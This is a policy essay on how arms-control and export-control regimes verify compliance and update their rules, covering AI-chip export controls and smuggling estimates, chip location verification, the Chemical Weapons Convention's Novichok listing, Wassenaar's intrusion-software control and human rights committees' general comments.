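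The Wassenaar Arrangement has a weaker version. If a member approves a sale of listed dual-use goods that another member refused within the past three years, it must tell the others within 60 days, but it need not ask them first. NTI points out that this discretion lets members apply the same controls differently. Members also exchange information about completed sales and risky arms flows, and compare experiences of licensing and enforcement, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

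Governments do not routinely share the intelligence behind a refusal, the full details of ordinary approvals or the results of end-use checks. The notices are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how often one member undercuts another. Russia belongs to three of the four regimes, which gives the other members a reason to leave out sensitive details. A buyer who has never applied for a licence generates no notice.

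AI chips mostly fall outside this exchange. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explained in June 2026 that US semiconductor controls often go beyond the lists the regimes have agreed. Russia has blocked several additions to those lists, and some countries have adopted their own semiconductor controls instead. A regime's members do not have to report refusals of goods that are not on its list. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, so the government with the most information about AI chips had less contact with the officials who might use it.

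The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires its parties to report their exports and imports of conventional weapons each year. Other governments and researchers can compare the exporter's report of a sale with the importer's, as the OPCW tries to do with chemicals. More than 80 per cent of the parties that owed a report for 2015 filed one, but the share had fallen to around 60 per cent by the early 2020s. A growing proportion of those that did report kept their figures from the public. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* adds that important suppliers and recipients of arms have still not joined. The treaty has no body that questions governments in public, as human rights committees do, so a government that stops reporting loses very little.

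### The UN panel on North Korea

The UN Security Council built a much stronger system for its sanctions on North Korea. In 2009 it created a panel of experts, later expanded to eight members, to investigate breaches. The panel could write to any UN member, shipping company, bank or manufacturer and compare the replies, but it had no access to North Korean factories and could not force anyone to answer.

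Suppose a tanker switches off its tracking signal for two days in the East China Sea, and a satellite photographs it beside a North Korean vessel. Port records may show that it arrived with less fuel than it loaded, and ownership records may identify the company that hired it. The captain can lie about any one of these, but would struggle to make them all agree.

Seized goods were often the best evidence. In July 2013, Panama stopped a North Korean ship, the *Chong Chon Gang*, and found two fighter aircraft and missile equipment from Cuba under thousands of tonnes of sugar. The panel examined the cargo and the ship's papers. It also traced foreign-made parts in rocket wreckage that South Korea had recovered from the sea. The panel relied on governments to search ships and hand over what they found, and several governments were unwilling to do so.

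On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted for renewal, and China abstained. The panel had been looking into suspected North Korean arms shipments to Russia, so the veto protected a party under investigation, as Russia's earlier veto had protected Syria. This time, governments had no body like the OPCW to take over the work.

In October 2024, the United States, Japan, South Korea and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the UN panel. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and its second, in October, covered cyber theft and North Korean IT workers abroad. No outsider can veto the team, and its members can supply their own intelligence. But it consists only of the United States and its allies or close partners, whereas the UN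 panel had included Russian and Chinese experts, whose agreement made its findings harder to dismiss. Governments outside the group also have less reason to answer its letters.

### US rules on AI chips

The United States has required licences for sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has tightened and loosened the rules several times. It now allows some sales of the H200, a successor to the H100. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that these sales help Chinese developers train leading models in the short term without slowing China's effort to replace American chips with its own.

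Export licensing depends on how well the government knows the buyer. According to Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared to be vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund. An empty office does not prove diversion, but an end-use check before approval would have been an inexpensive way to find out whether the office was in use.

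Until recently, a Chinese company could also generally rent time on restricted chips in another country, provided it was not on a sanctions list and did not use them for a prohibited purpose. The chips could stay in Malaysia, for example, while the company sent its data and received the trained model over the internet. No controlled item entered China, so customs records contained nothing unusual.

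Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). "Commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose posts for social media users, are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files certain reports.

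Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed in the earlier training example, 760 chips would take about seven and a half months to do what 10,000 chips finish in two and a half weeks. The threshold counts chips across data centres that work together as one system, but a customer might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. Splitting work this way would be much easier for many small jobs than for one large training run.

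The rule also covers later changes of use. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence before it starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company. Data centres already doing so had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Much of the evidence for enforcing this will be in the data centres' own customer records. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an operator cannot avoid liability by refusing to ask who owns its customer. But a customer can still hide behind a shell company, and remote use involves no shipment for customs officers to inspect.

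### How many chips reached China illegally

The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute were smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches one H100 chip's 8-bit processing speed, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The central figure would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

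Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling in two ways. The first started from chips that left legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations for 2024 and 2025 alleged that about 282,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or had disappeared. Epoch AI lowered this figure to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of the total, a guess influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

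The result depends heavily on that guess. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 350,000 if investigators had found 80 per cent of smuggling, and 2.8 million if they had found 10 per cent. Epoch AI's median for this method was 530,000.

The second method estimated smuggling from the grey market inside China, using journalists' counts of sellers and reports of how much each one sold. For example, 70 sellers moving 2,000 chips each would account for 140,000 chips a year. Epoch AI assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total to about 170,000. Across its full range of assumptions, this method gave a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents over the whole period.

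Two cases supply almost nine-tenths of the evidence of chip diversion. In one, US prosecutors charged people connected with the server maker Supermicro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's data centres found servers equivalent to about 86,000. Comparing the two figures, as a chemical inspector does in a mass balance, leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. They may have gone to China, but they could also have been in a warehouse or on their way to another site. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

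Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for both years. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its grey-market method on the same work, so a mistake in the CNAS assumptions could affect all three. Epoch AI also narrowed its final range by averaging its two methods, so the true uncertainty is wider if both methods share an error.

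### Prosecutions and routes

US prosecutors have charged eleven people in four large chip-smuggling cases since November 2025, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). In each case, a company bought the chips, false paperwork hid the real customer, and the shipment went through another country.

| Case | Goods and route | Amount cited | What the amount measures |
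|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Servers with B200 and H200 chips, through a company in Southeast Asia | $510 million | Servers that went on to China, out of $2.5 billion sold to that company |
| Earthmade Computer | Servers from Los Angeles through Kuala Lumpur | $300 million | Total value of the scheme |
| Hao Global | H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina | $160 million | Chips exported or attempted |
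| Janford Realtor | 400 A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand | $3.9 million | Payments received from China |

The amounts add up to about $974 million, but the total mixes goods, payments and failed attempts, and some of the charges remain unproved. The total mainly reflects which cases prosecutors were able to build rather than how much smuggling took place.

The schemes got past different checks. Hao Global labelled its chips "adapter modules" and "computer servers", which misled anyone who relied on the shipping documents. The Janford group, whose company posed as an estate agency, used fake contracts. In the Supermicro case, the indictment alleges that the defendants set out non-working replica servers for auditors to count. Counting alone would not expose such replicas, so end-use checks need to confirm that the machines are running and that the chips inside have the right serial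 numbers.

Other routes may not need forged papers. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into US companies with Chinese owners, some of which leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The first sale, to the US company, happens inside the United States, so it is not an export and normally needs no licence. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities were another channel.

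The manufacturer may know more than the government about where its chips have gone. Epoch AI notes that one large order from a Chinese broker triggered an on-site inspection by Nvidia's own staff. In October 2026, Dent reported in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials had found gaps in the company's checks on its customers. The following month, 15 national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had continued to supply customers after receiving evidence of smuggling, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). Their letter does not establish that Nvidia did so.

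### Checking where a chip is

US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging can reveal the route, but it is useless once someone unpacks the server. Several proposals would therefore have the chip itself help prove its location.

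In the leading method, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds means that the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server there, and a smuggler could only lengthen that delay.

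Slow replies are harder to interpret. A congested network can make a chip in the right place look distant and cause a false alarm. A chip that doesn't answer may be in China, but its owner may also have switched it off. And a smuggler who extracted the secret key could have another computer answer from the approved location.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this method with alternatives such as video inspections and inventory software. It finds that timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, would be the most robust option. CSET judges that such a system would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that its shortcomings are serious and have received too little attention. It recommends that a certified third party run the servers, and that a single body track where each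 chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Otherwise, exporters and later owners would each know only part of a chip's history.

The equipment would be cheap by industry standards. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. This excludes the cost of the inspectors needed to investigate the leads, who are already the scarcest part of the system.

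Opponents of location tracking object that knowing where a chip is reveals little about how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore might run services for an American company or help train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to rely on location alone, especially now that the rules cover remote access. The objection is weaker when location is used to detect smuggling, because the chip's presence in China is itself the violation.

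In early December 2026, no US law required location checks. The Chip Security Act would require them, and Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Timed signals would qualify, but so would periodic audits and statements from companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The law could therefore end up requiring more self-reporting. Rehman objects that periodic audits give a smuggler time to prepare, unless inspectors arrive at random or on very short notice.

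The technology is further along than the law. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was running in. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account. Optional software does little to help find smuggled chips, because smugglers have no reason to install it.

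### Information and denial

Governments can use export controls to learn who buys what or to stop purchases, but the two aims conflict. Buyers have a reason to disclose their names, quantities and plans if they expect approval, and to conceal their purchases if they expect a refusal. Through such disclosures, China's controls on critical minerals have given it a far more detailed picture of which foreign companies depend on its products, according to SIPRI.

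Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful chip, to comply with earlier US rules. China had legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, all in Nvidia's sales records, before the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers then brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China by July. The licence requirement denied China many chips, but it also helped move part of the trade to sellers who keep no records for the US government.

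Denying chips to China also has limits. Mills reports that Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent. A chip made and installed in China never appears in an export record. Domestic production can also hide foreign supply. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

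China has made no commitment on this subject, so these results do not measure how well it would keep one. The smuggling figures show how many chips can go missing when the destination government does not help look for them. Beijing has publicly opposed the US chip measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and a trader who sells smuggled Nvidia chips in Shenzhen breaks no Chinese law. If China accepted limits of its own, its police, customs officers and tax inspectors could look for undeclared chips, and a failure to do so would count against it.

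An agreement would still start with this uncertainty. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 130 times the 10,000 chips in the earlier training example. China could narrow the gap by declaring what chips its companies hold, but some of those companies would have to admit owning chips that the United States considers to have been obtained in violation of its export controls, and they would probably want a promise of amnesty first.

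## How each system keeps its rules up to date

The first US limits on AI chips for China, from October 2022, applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Within weeks Nvidia announced the A800, a version of an existing chip with its connections slowed to below the limit. A year later US officials dropped the speed test and relied on processing performance, which restricted the A800 too. They could act that quickly because a single government writes the rules. An AI treaty would have to keep up with equally fast changes, but several governments would have to agree to each new rule.

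The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with new technology through a ban broad enough to cover chemicals nobody has invented yet and a list that governments have changed very rarely. Export-control regimes rely on lists that members amend by unanimous agreement. Human rights committees publish new interpretations of the treaty text without changing it.

### A ban defined by purpose

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains the general purpose criterion, under which chlorine counted as a weapon in Syria. It permits chemicals for purposes that include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement, as long as the types and quantities held suit those purposes.

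A hospital may keep ampoules of fentanyl, a strong painkiller. An army unit with 200 kilograms of it in spray canisters could not call it medicine, because neither the amount nor the form suits a medical use. This reasoning does not depend on fentanyl being on a list, so it would also apply to a poison first made next year.

Declarations and routine inspections depend on the schedules and tonnage thresholds. A new nerve agent is illegal as soon as someone makes it as a weapon, but a government does not have to declare a laboratory that makes a few grams of it until the agent is added to the schedules.

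The Novichok case supports two views of the criterion. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, consider it central to the treaty's resilience because it prohibits purposes rather than specific technologies. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, is more concerned about the list, and about how much weaker a general ban becomes when officials apply it through named substances.

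### Novichok agents

Soviet chemists began developing the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, revealed its existence in a Moscow newspaper in September 1992, four months before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. He published chemical structures in a memoir in the late 2000s.

Western governments already knew about the programme, but according to Costanzi and Koblentz they did not try to add Novichoks to the treaty's list. Listing them could have exposed intelligence sources and would have told other countries about a new class of weapon. Any public list of dangerous things has this drawback, because each entry has to identify what it controls.

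The secrecy kept the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, from assessing the threat. Kelle reports that when the board considered Novichoks in 2011, it had no information that could confirm the rumours. The published structures contradicted one another, and the board had no verifiable data on how toxic the chemicals were or how to detect them. Some governments could probably have helped, but they did not share what they knew.

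The poisoning of Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury on 4 March 2018 changed this. A month later, Guatemala asked the OPCW whether the attack should lead to a change in the list. Russia suggested that the Director-General draft one, but under the treaty only a member state can formally propose a change. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States did so in October 2018.

The treaty has a shorter procedure for changing its schedules than for changing its main text. The Director-General evaluates the proposal and the Executive Council makes a recommendation. Members then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands, and an approved change takes effect 180 days after governments receive formal notice of it. If any member objects, the proposal goes to the annual conference of all members.

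The Council endorsed the three countries' proposal on 14 January 2019. Russia had meanwhile submitted its own five-part proposal. The Council rejected it in February, largely because OPCW staff had found that one part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. In April, Russia objected to the endorsement and Burundi objected to the rejection, so both proposals went to the conference in November. Russia dropped the disputed part, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's (2019) consolidated text.

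The first proposal could have taken effect in about October 2019, so the objections delayed the update by roughly eight months, but the list gained an extra Novichok agent and two families of carbamates, a different type of nerve poison that the United States had studied during the Cold War. Russia and its accusers agreed on this while disagreeing on almost everything else at the OPCW.

A government that works with the new chemicals now has to declare its facilities and accept inspections. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year of Schedule 1 chemicals for research or medicine are exempt. Governments also do not have to declare facilities they dismantled before the change. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that in April 2018, a month after the Salisbury attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, chemists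 had developed Novichoks. If Russia finished before the change took effect in June 2020, it would not have to declare the site. Laboratories also had to wait until March 2021, three years after the attack, for the Executive Council to approve the first official reference data on the new chemicals to compare with their samples.

Three of the new entries cover whole families of chemicals, and the fourth covers only one compound. A family entry leaves some parts of the molecule open, so if three positions can each hold any of ten carbon chains, one entry covers 1,000 chemicals. A chemist can avoid a single-compound entry by changing one chain. Costanzi and Koblentz therefore recommended listing the rest of the fourth entry's family, along with another family that Mirzayanov had described.

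In August 2020, about ten weeks after the amended list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not on it. The molecule combined features of several chemicals that states had just added. It was still a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, so using it was illegal, but governments did not have to declare any work on it. Kelle urged members to reaffirm the criterion at their 2023 review conference, but the conference ended without an agreed final document.

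### Drugs sprayed on crowds

On 26 October 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of people. The gas killed 129 hostages, according to a US State Department statement quoted by the news site LatestLY. Drugs of this type act on the central nervous system, and nobody can control the dose each person breathes in a crowded hall.

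The treaty permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control, but does not make clear whether police may use anything stronger than tear gas. A government could therefore develop an incapacitating weapon and describe the work as policing. The U.S. State Department said it sought a decision partly out of concern that Iran and Russia were pursuing incapacitating drugs for offensive purposes.

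On 1 December 2021, OPCW members voted 85 to 10 for a shared understanding that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. They did this without amending any list of chemicals. Their decision, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), restates that the treaty's prohibitions are not limited to listed chemicals. This approach avoids the gap that Navalny's poisoners exploited, because a modified molecule is still covered if it acts on the central nervous system.

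Russia's ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision does not specify which chemicals it covers. He told the Russian state news agency TASS that there are about 10,000 of them, with uses in farming, medicine and other areas. The number is irrelevant, because the decision restricts what police may spray on people and does not affect hospitals or farms. His complaint about vagueness is fairer, since a police force that buys a new irritant may not know whether the decision covers it.

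The decision, which came 19 years after the theatre siege, also has limited support. Of the OPCW's 193 members, 85 voted for it and 98 voted neither for nor against. It mainly takes away an excuse and did not create any new declarations or inspections.

### What the OPCW's scientists advise on AI

The Scientific Advisory Board can warn and recommend, but it cannot change the rules. It began examining AI well before most governments took an interest. In 2012 the board noted the growth of shared chemical databases, and in 2018 its report to the members' five-yearly review conference included a section on big data and AI.

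In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, reported that they had taken a drug-discovery program designed to avoid toxic molecules and changed it to favor them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many molecules the researchers had never seen. They made none of them, so nobody knows how many would work. If only one in a thousand did, that would still be 40 poisons, whereas governments had needed 13 months to agree on four new list entries.

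The OPCW's Director-General announced a working group on AI in July 2024. Its 15 members worked throughout 2025 and published their findings in March 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They found that AI planning tools combined with automated laboratories reduce the need for experienced chemists. This could weaken some traditional signs of a weapons programme, such as a concentration of specialists at one site. The group suggested that governments look for other signs, including unusual questions to chemical-synthesis software and anonymous access to it.

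The group made 16 recommendations. One is for software that translates declarations and turns them into searchable data, with an expert approving each record. Another is to check declarations for inconsistencies automatically, which could help with the mismatched import and export records. The group also wants the OPCW to explore AI tools that map the chemicals around known nerve agents and find ways to make such agents from unlisted ingredients. This would reveal gaps in the list. The map would be very useful to a weapon maker, so the OPCW would have to keep it secret, as Western governments did with Novichoks.

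None of the working group's 16 recommendations would add chemicals to the schedules or change a declaration threshold. Most depend on the OPCW finding money and hiring data scientists, and the group relied on funding from the European Union and the United States. The group acknowledged that any single assessment will go out of date and asked the OPCW to keep monitoring the field.

### The control on intrusion software

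The Wassenaar Arrangement amends its control lists by consensus at a plenary that normally takes place once a year, according to NTI, so any member can block a change. The pandemic interrupted these meetings, and the plenary of late 2022 was the first since 2019, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022).

The Wassenaar regime can sometimes add controls fairly quickly, even though its members decide by consensus. In March 2011, Egyptian protesters entered a state security building and found a sales offer for FinFisher, a program that lets police take over a suspect's computer. Researchers later discovered that someone had used it against activists from Bahrain. In December 2013, Wassenaar members agreed to control tools of this kind.

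Members had trouble defining what they wanted to control. The new entry described "intrusion software" as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections to take data or change how a program runs. Members controlled the systems for creating and operating intrusion software, along with the technical information needed to develop it, but they left the software itself uncontrolled so that someone carrying an infected laptop across a border would not break the law.

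Security researchers develop such information every day. Suppose a researcher in Berlin finds a flaw in an American phone. To prove the flaw is real, the researcher writes code that defeats the phone's protections and emails it to the manufacturer with an explanation. Read literally, the 2013 entry could require an export licence for that email. The researcher would have to wait for the licence while criminals might be using the same flaw.

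The European Union applied the control from the end of 2014. When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. The United States had agreed to the text in Vienna, but it did not apply it at home and asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017, the members exempted information that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. The revised control took effect in the United States only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

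Governments agreed Wassenaar's 2013 text in less than three years, then took another four to correct it. Their delegations discuss drafts in confidence in the Experts Group, and the researchers whose work the control affected learned its wording only after it was agreed. A public consultation before December 2013 might have delayed the rule by a year but avoided most of the four years spent correcting it. Under the correction, whether the same code needs a licence depends on why someone sends it.

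The EU took this further when it rewrote its export law in 2021. Exporters of unlisted surveillance technology may need a licence if they know the buyer intends to use it for repression. Like the general purpose criterion, this covers products that do not exist yet, but it depends on what an exporter knows and is willing to admit.

### Russia's veto and the ways around it

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked new entries in the three regimes to which it belongs. Members cannot easily remove it. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) cites CSIS, a Washington think tank, which points out that Russia would not vote for its own expulsion. Russia says it is staying partly to make sure that the arrangement "is not directed against it".

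Other members therefore began to adopt the blocked entries in their own laws, an approach that officials call "Wassenaar minus one". In 2023, Spain added quantum computers, which could eventually break widely used encryption, to its national list. Britain, France, Canada and the Netherlands followed, and in September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and some 3D printing. Several countries set the same threshold of 34 qubits, the basic units of information in a quantum computer, without publishing their reasons. The shared number suggests that they copied a draft they had discussed together. SIPRI notes that Wassenaar gave governments a forum for discussing these controls even though it could not adopt them.

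The US rule gave other governments a reason to adopt equivalent controls, because exporters could ship the newly controlled goods without a separate licence to many countries that had done so. This partly substituted for a common list, but only for countries that the US government chose to include.

The EU's common list normally copied what the regimes had agreed, which created a legal problem. EU countries could write national lists, which other EU countries may then apply to their own exports, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. But an exporter could still face different rules in neighbouring countries. In January 2024, the European Commission proposed using an existing power to add items that one regime member had blocked and the others supported, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

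EU law lets the Commission update the EU control list to reflect international commitments that member states have accepted. The Commission used that power on 8 September 2025 to add quantum technology, chipmaking and testing equipment, certain chips and some 3D printers. Controls on the blocked items had never been adopted by Wassenaar, but the Commission treated them as commitments that EU members had accepted as participants in it. *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (Ghebregergis, Lorello and Agius, 2026) describes this as the first time that the EU list included controls without unanimous agreement in the regimes.

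That is a generous reading of the word "commitment", which would help an exporter challenge the rule in court. The approach also works only while EU governments agree. The Commission's choice is still easy to understand, because the alternative was to let Russia decide what European companies had to license while Europe was arming Ukraine. It did the same again in September 2026, adding more chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026).

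Even updates that nobody opposes take time to become law. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives the dates for the EU's six list updates from 2021 to 2025. They were published 63 to 91 days after adoption, partly because the Council and the European Parliament have two months to object. When the Commission withdrew simplified export permits for Russia in May 2022, it published the change the next day. Most of the delay comes before adoption, while officials turn the regimes' decisions into EU law. Wassenaar held its last reported plenary on 3 and 4 December 2025, and the EU's version of that year's changes took effect eleven and a half months later, on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide from an export software company.

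The plenary itself dealt with less contentious technology. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer mattered militarily. The chair's summary mentions neither quantum computers nor AI chips. Removing outdated entries is useful because each one takes up time that licensing officers could spend on dangerous items. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

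National controls keep the rules current, but members share less information because they need not report refusals to export goods that aren't on the common list. SIPRI found in its 2026 yearbook that states increasingly act alone or through other groupings, though none has made a serious effort to dismantle the regimes.

### New interpretations of human rights treaties

Human rights committees can update their rules without a vote by governments. They publish general comments (some committees call them general recommendations), which explain how a treaty applies to a subject. A committee typically holds a public discussion, invites states and campaigners to respond to a draft, and adopts a final text.

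The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, from 1966, protects privacy but doesn't mention computers. In December 1968 the UN General Assembly asked for a study of how electronics might affect people's rights. In its 1988 comment on privacy, the Human Rights Committee, which first met in 1977, required states to regulate by law the personal information that public authorities and private bodies keep on computers. It also said people should be able to find out what is stored about them.

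The comment was still useful a quarter of a century later. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of US electronic surveillance in 2013, the committee questioned the United States under the covenant and called in March 2014 for changes to the surveillance programmes, without needing a new rule on internet data. The United States replied that the covenant does not apply to its treatment of people outside its territory, so it did not accept the committee's interpretation for most of the foreigners under surveillance.

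The 1988 comment also shows how imprecise such texts can be. One sentence says that surveillance, "whether electronic or otherwise", should be prohibited, which on its own would seem to rule out all wiretaps. But the sentences before it allow governments to interfere with private communications if a law sets out the circumstances and an authority approves each case.

The racial discrimination committee acted faster on algorithms. In May 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica reported that a program for predicting reoffending wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The committee held a discussion on racial profiling in November 2017 and adopted its recommendation in November 2020. In it, the committee asks states to assess how algorithmic profiling would affect human rights before police use it, and to consider a trial period under independent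 supervision.

The recommendation does not specify how to measure discrimination, and whether a program is found to discriminate can depend on the measure. Suppose a program assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 300 people in the first group and 100 in the second will reoffend. In each group, the program flags 80 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. But it wrongly flags 160 of the 700 people in the first group who will not reoffend, or 23 per cent, and about 53 of the 900 in the second, or 6 per cent. A government defending the program and a campaigner condemning it could both cite accurate figures, so an inspector with a checklist would need to know which figure counts.

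The child rights committee held a discussion on digital media in September 2014 and adopted its comment on the digital environment in March 2021, after consulting 709 children in 28 countries. The comment covers automated decisions, profiling and targeted advertising. It was broad enough to apply to AI chatbots when they reached the public the following year, although its drafters are unlikely to have had such products in mind. Early in 2026, several UN bodies issued a joint statement on AI and the rights of the child. Such a statement can draw attention to new risks, but it carries less weight than a committee's formal interpretation of its treaty.

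States sometimes reject the committees' authority to reinterpret what they signed. In 1994 the Human Rights Committee claimed the power to judge whether the exceptions states attach when they join a treaty are valid. The United States, Britain and France objected in writing. Governments can dispute a general comment because they never voted on it, whereas 85 of them voted for the OPCW decision of 2021. The funding crisis also limits updates, because a committee that has lost a session must choose between drafting a comment on AI and reviewing states that have already waited for years.

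### How long each change took

The table measures each delay from an early public warning. The choice of starting point affects the length of the delay, especially for quantum computers, where the warning is a US request for comments on which emerging technologies to control.

| Technology | First warning | Rule change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok agents | September 1992, Mirzayanov's article | November 2019, added to Schedule 1 | 27 years, or 21 months after Salisbury |
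| Aerosolised drugs | October 2002, Moscow theatre siege | December 2021, OPCW decision | 19 years |
| AI-designed poisons | 2022, company experiment | None to the schedules; the general ban already applies | Over 4 years so far |
| Intrusion software | March 2011, discovery in Egypt | December 2013, corrected December 2017 | Under 3 years, then 4 more |
| Quantum computers | November 2018, US consultation | September 2025, EU list; none by Wassenaar as of its 2025 plenary | Almost 7 years |
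| AI chips below the US limit | November 2022, A800 announced | October 2023, new US definition | 11 months |
| Computer records | December 1968, UN request for a study | 1988, comment on privacy | About 19 years |
| Algorithmic profiling | May 2016, ProPublica report | November 2020, recommendation | Four and a half years |
| Children's digital rights | September 2014, committee discussion | March 2021, general comment | Six and a half years |

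Formal procedures account for little of the longest delay, the 27 years in the Novichok case. Twenty-six of those years passed before any state proposed a change, and the proposal then took 13 months. States acted when an attack produced samples that independent laboratories could test, which ended the argument about whether the chemicals existed. The discovery in Egypt had a similar effect for intrusion software. Where the evidence stays inside intelligence agencies or companies, a rule can go unchanged for decades even if the amendment procedure is quick.

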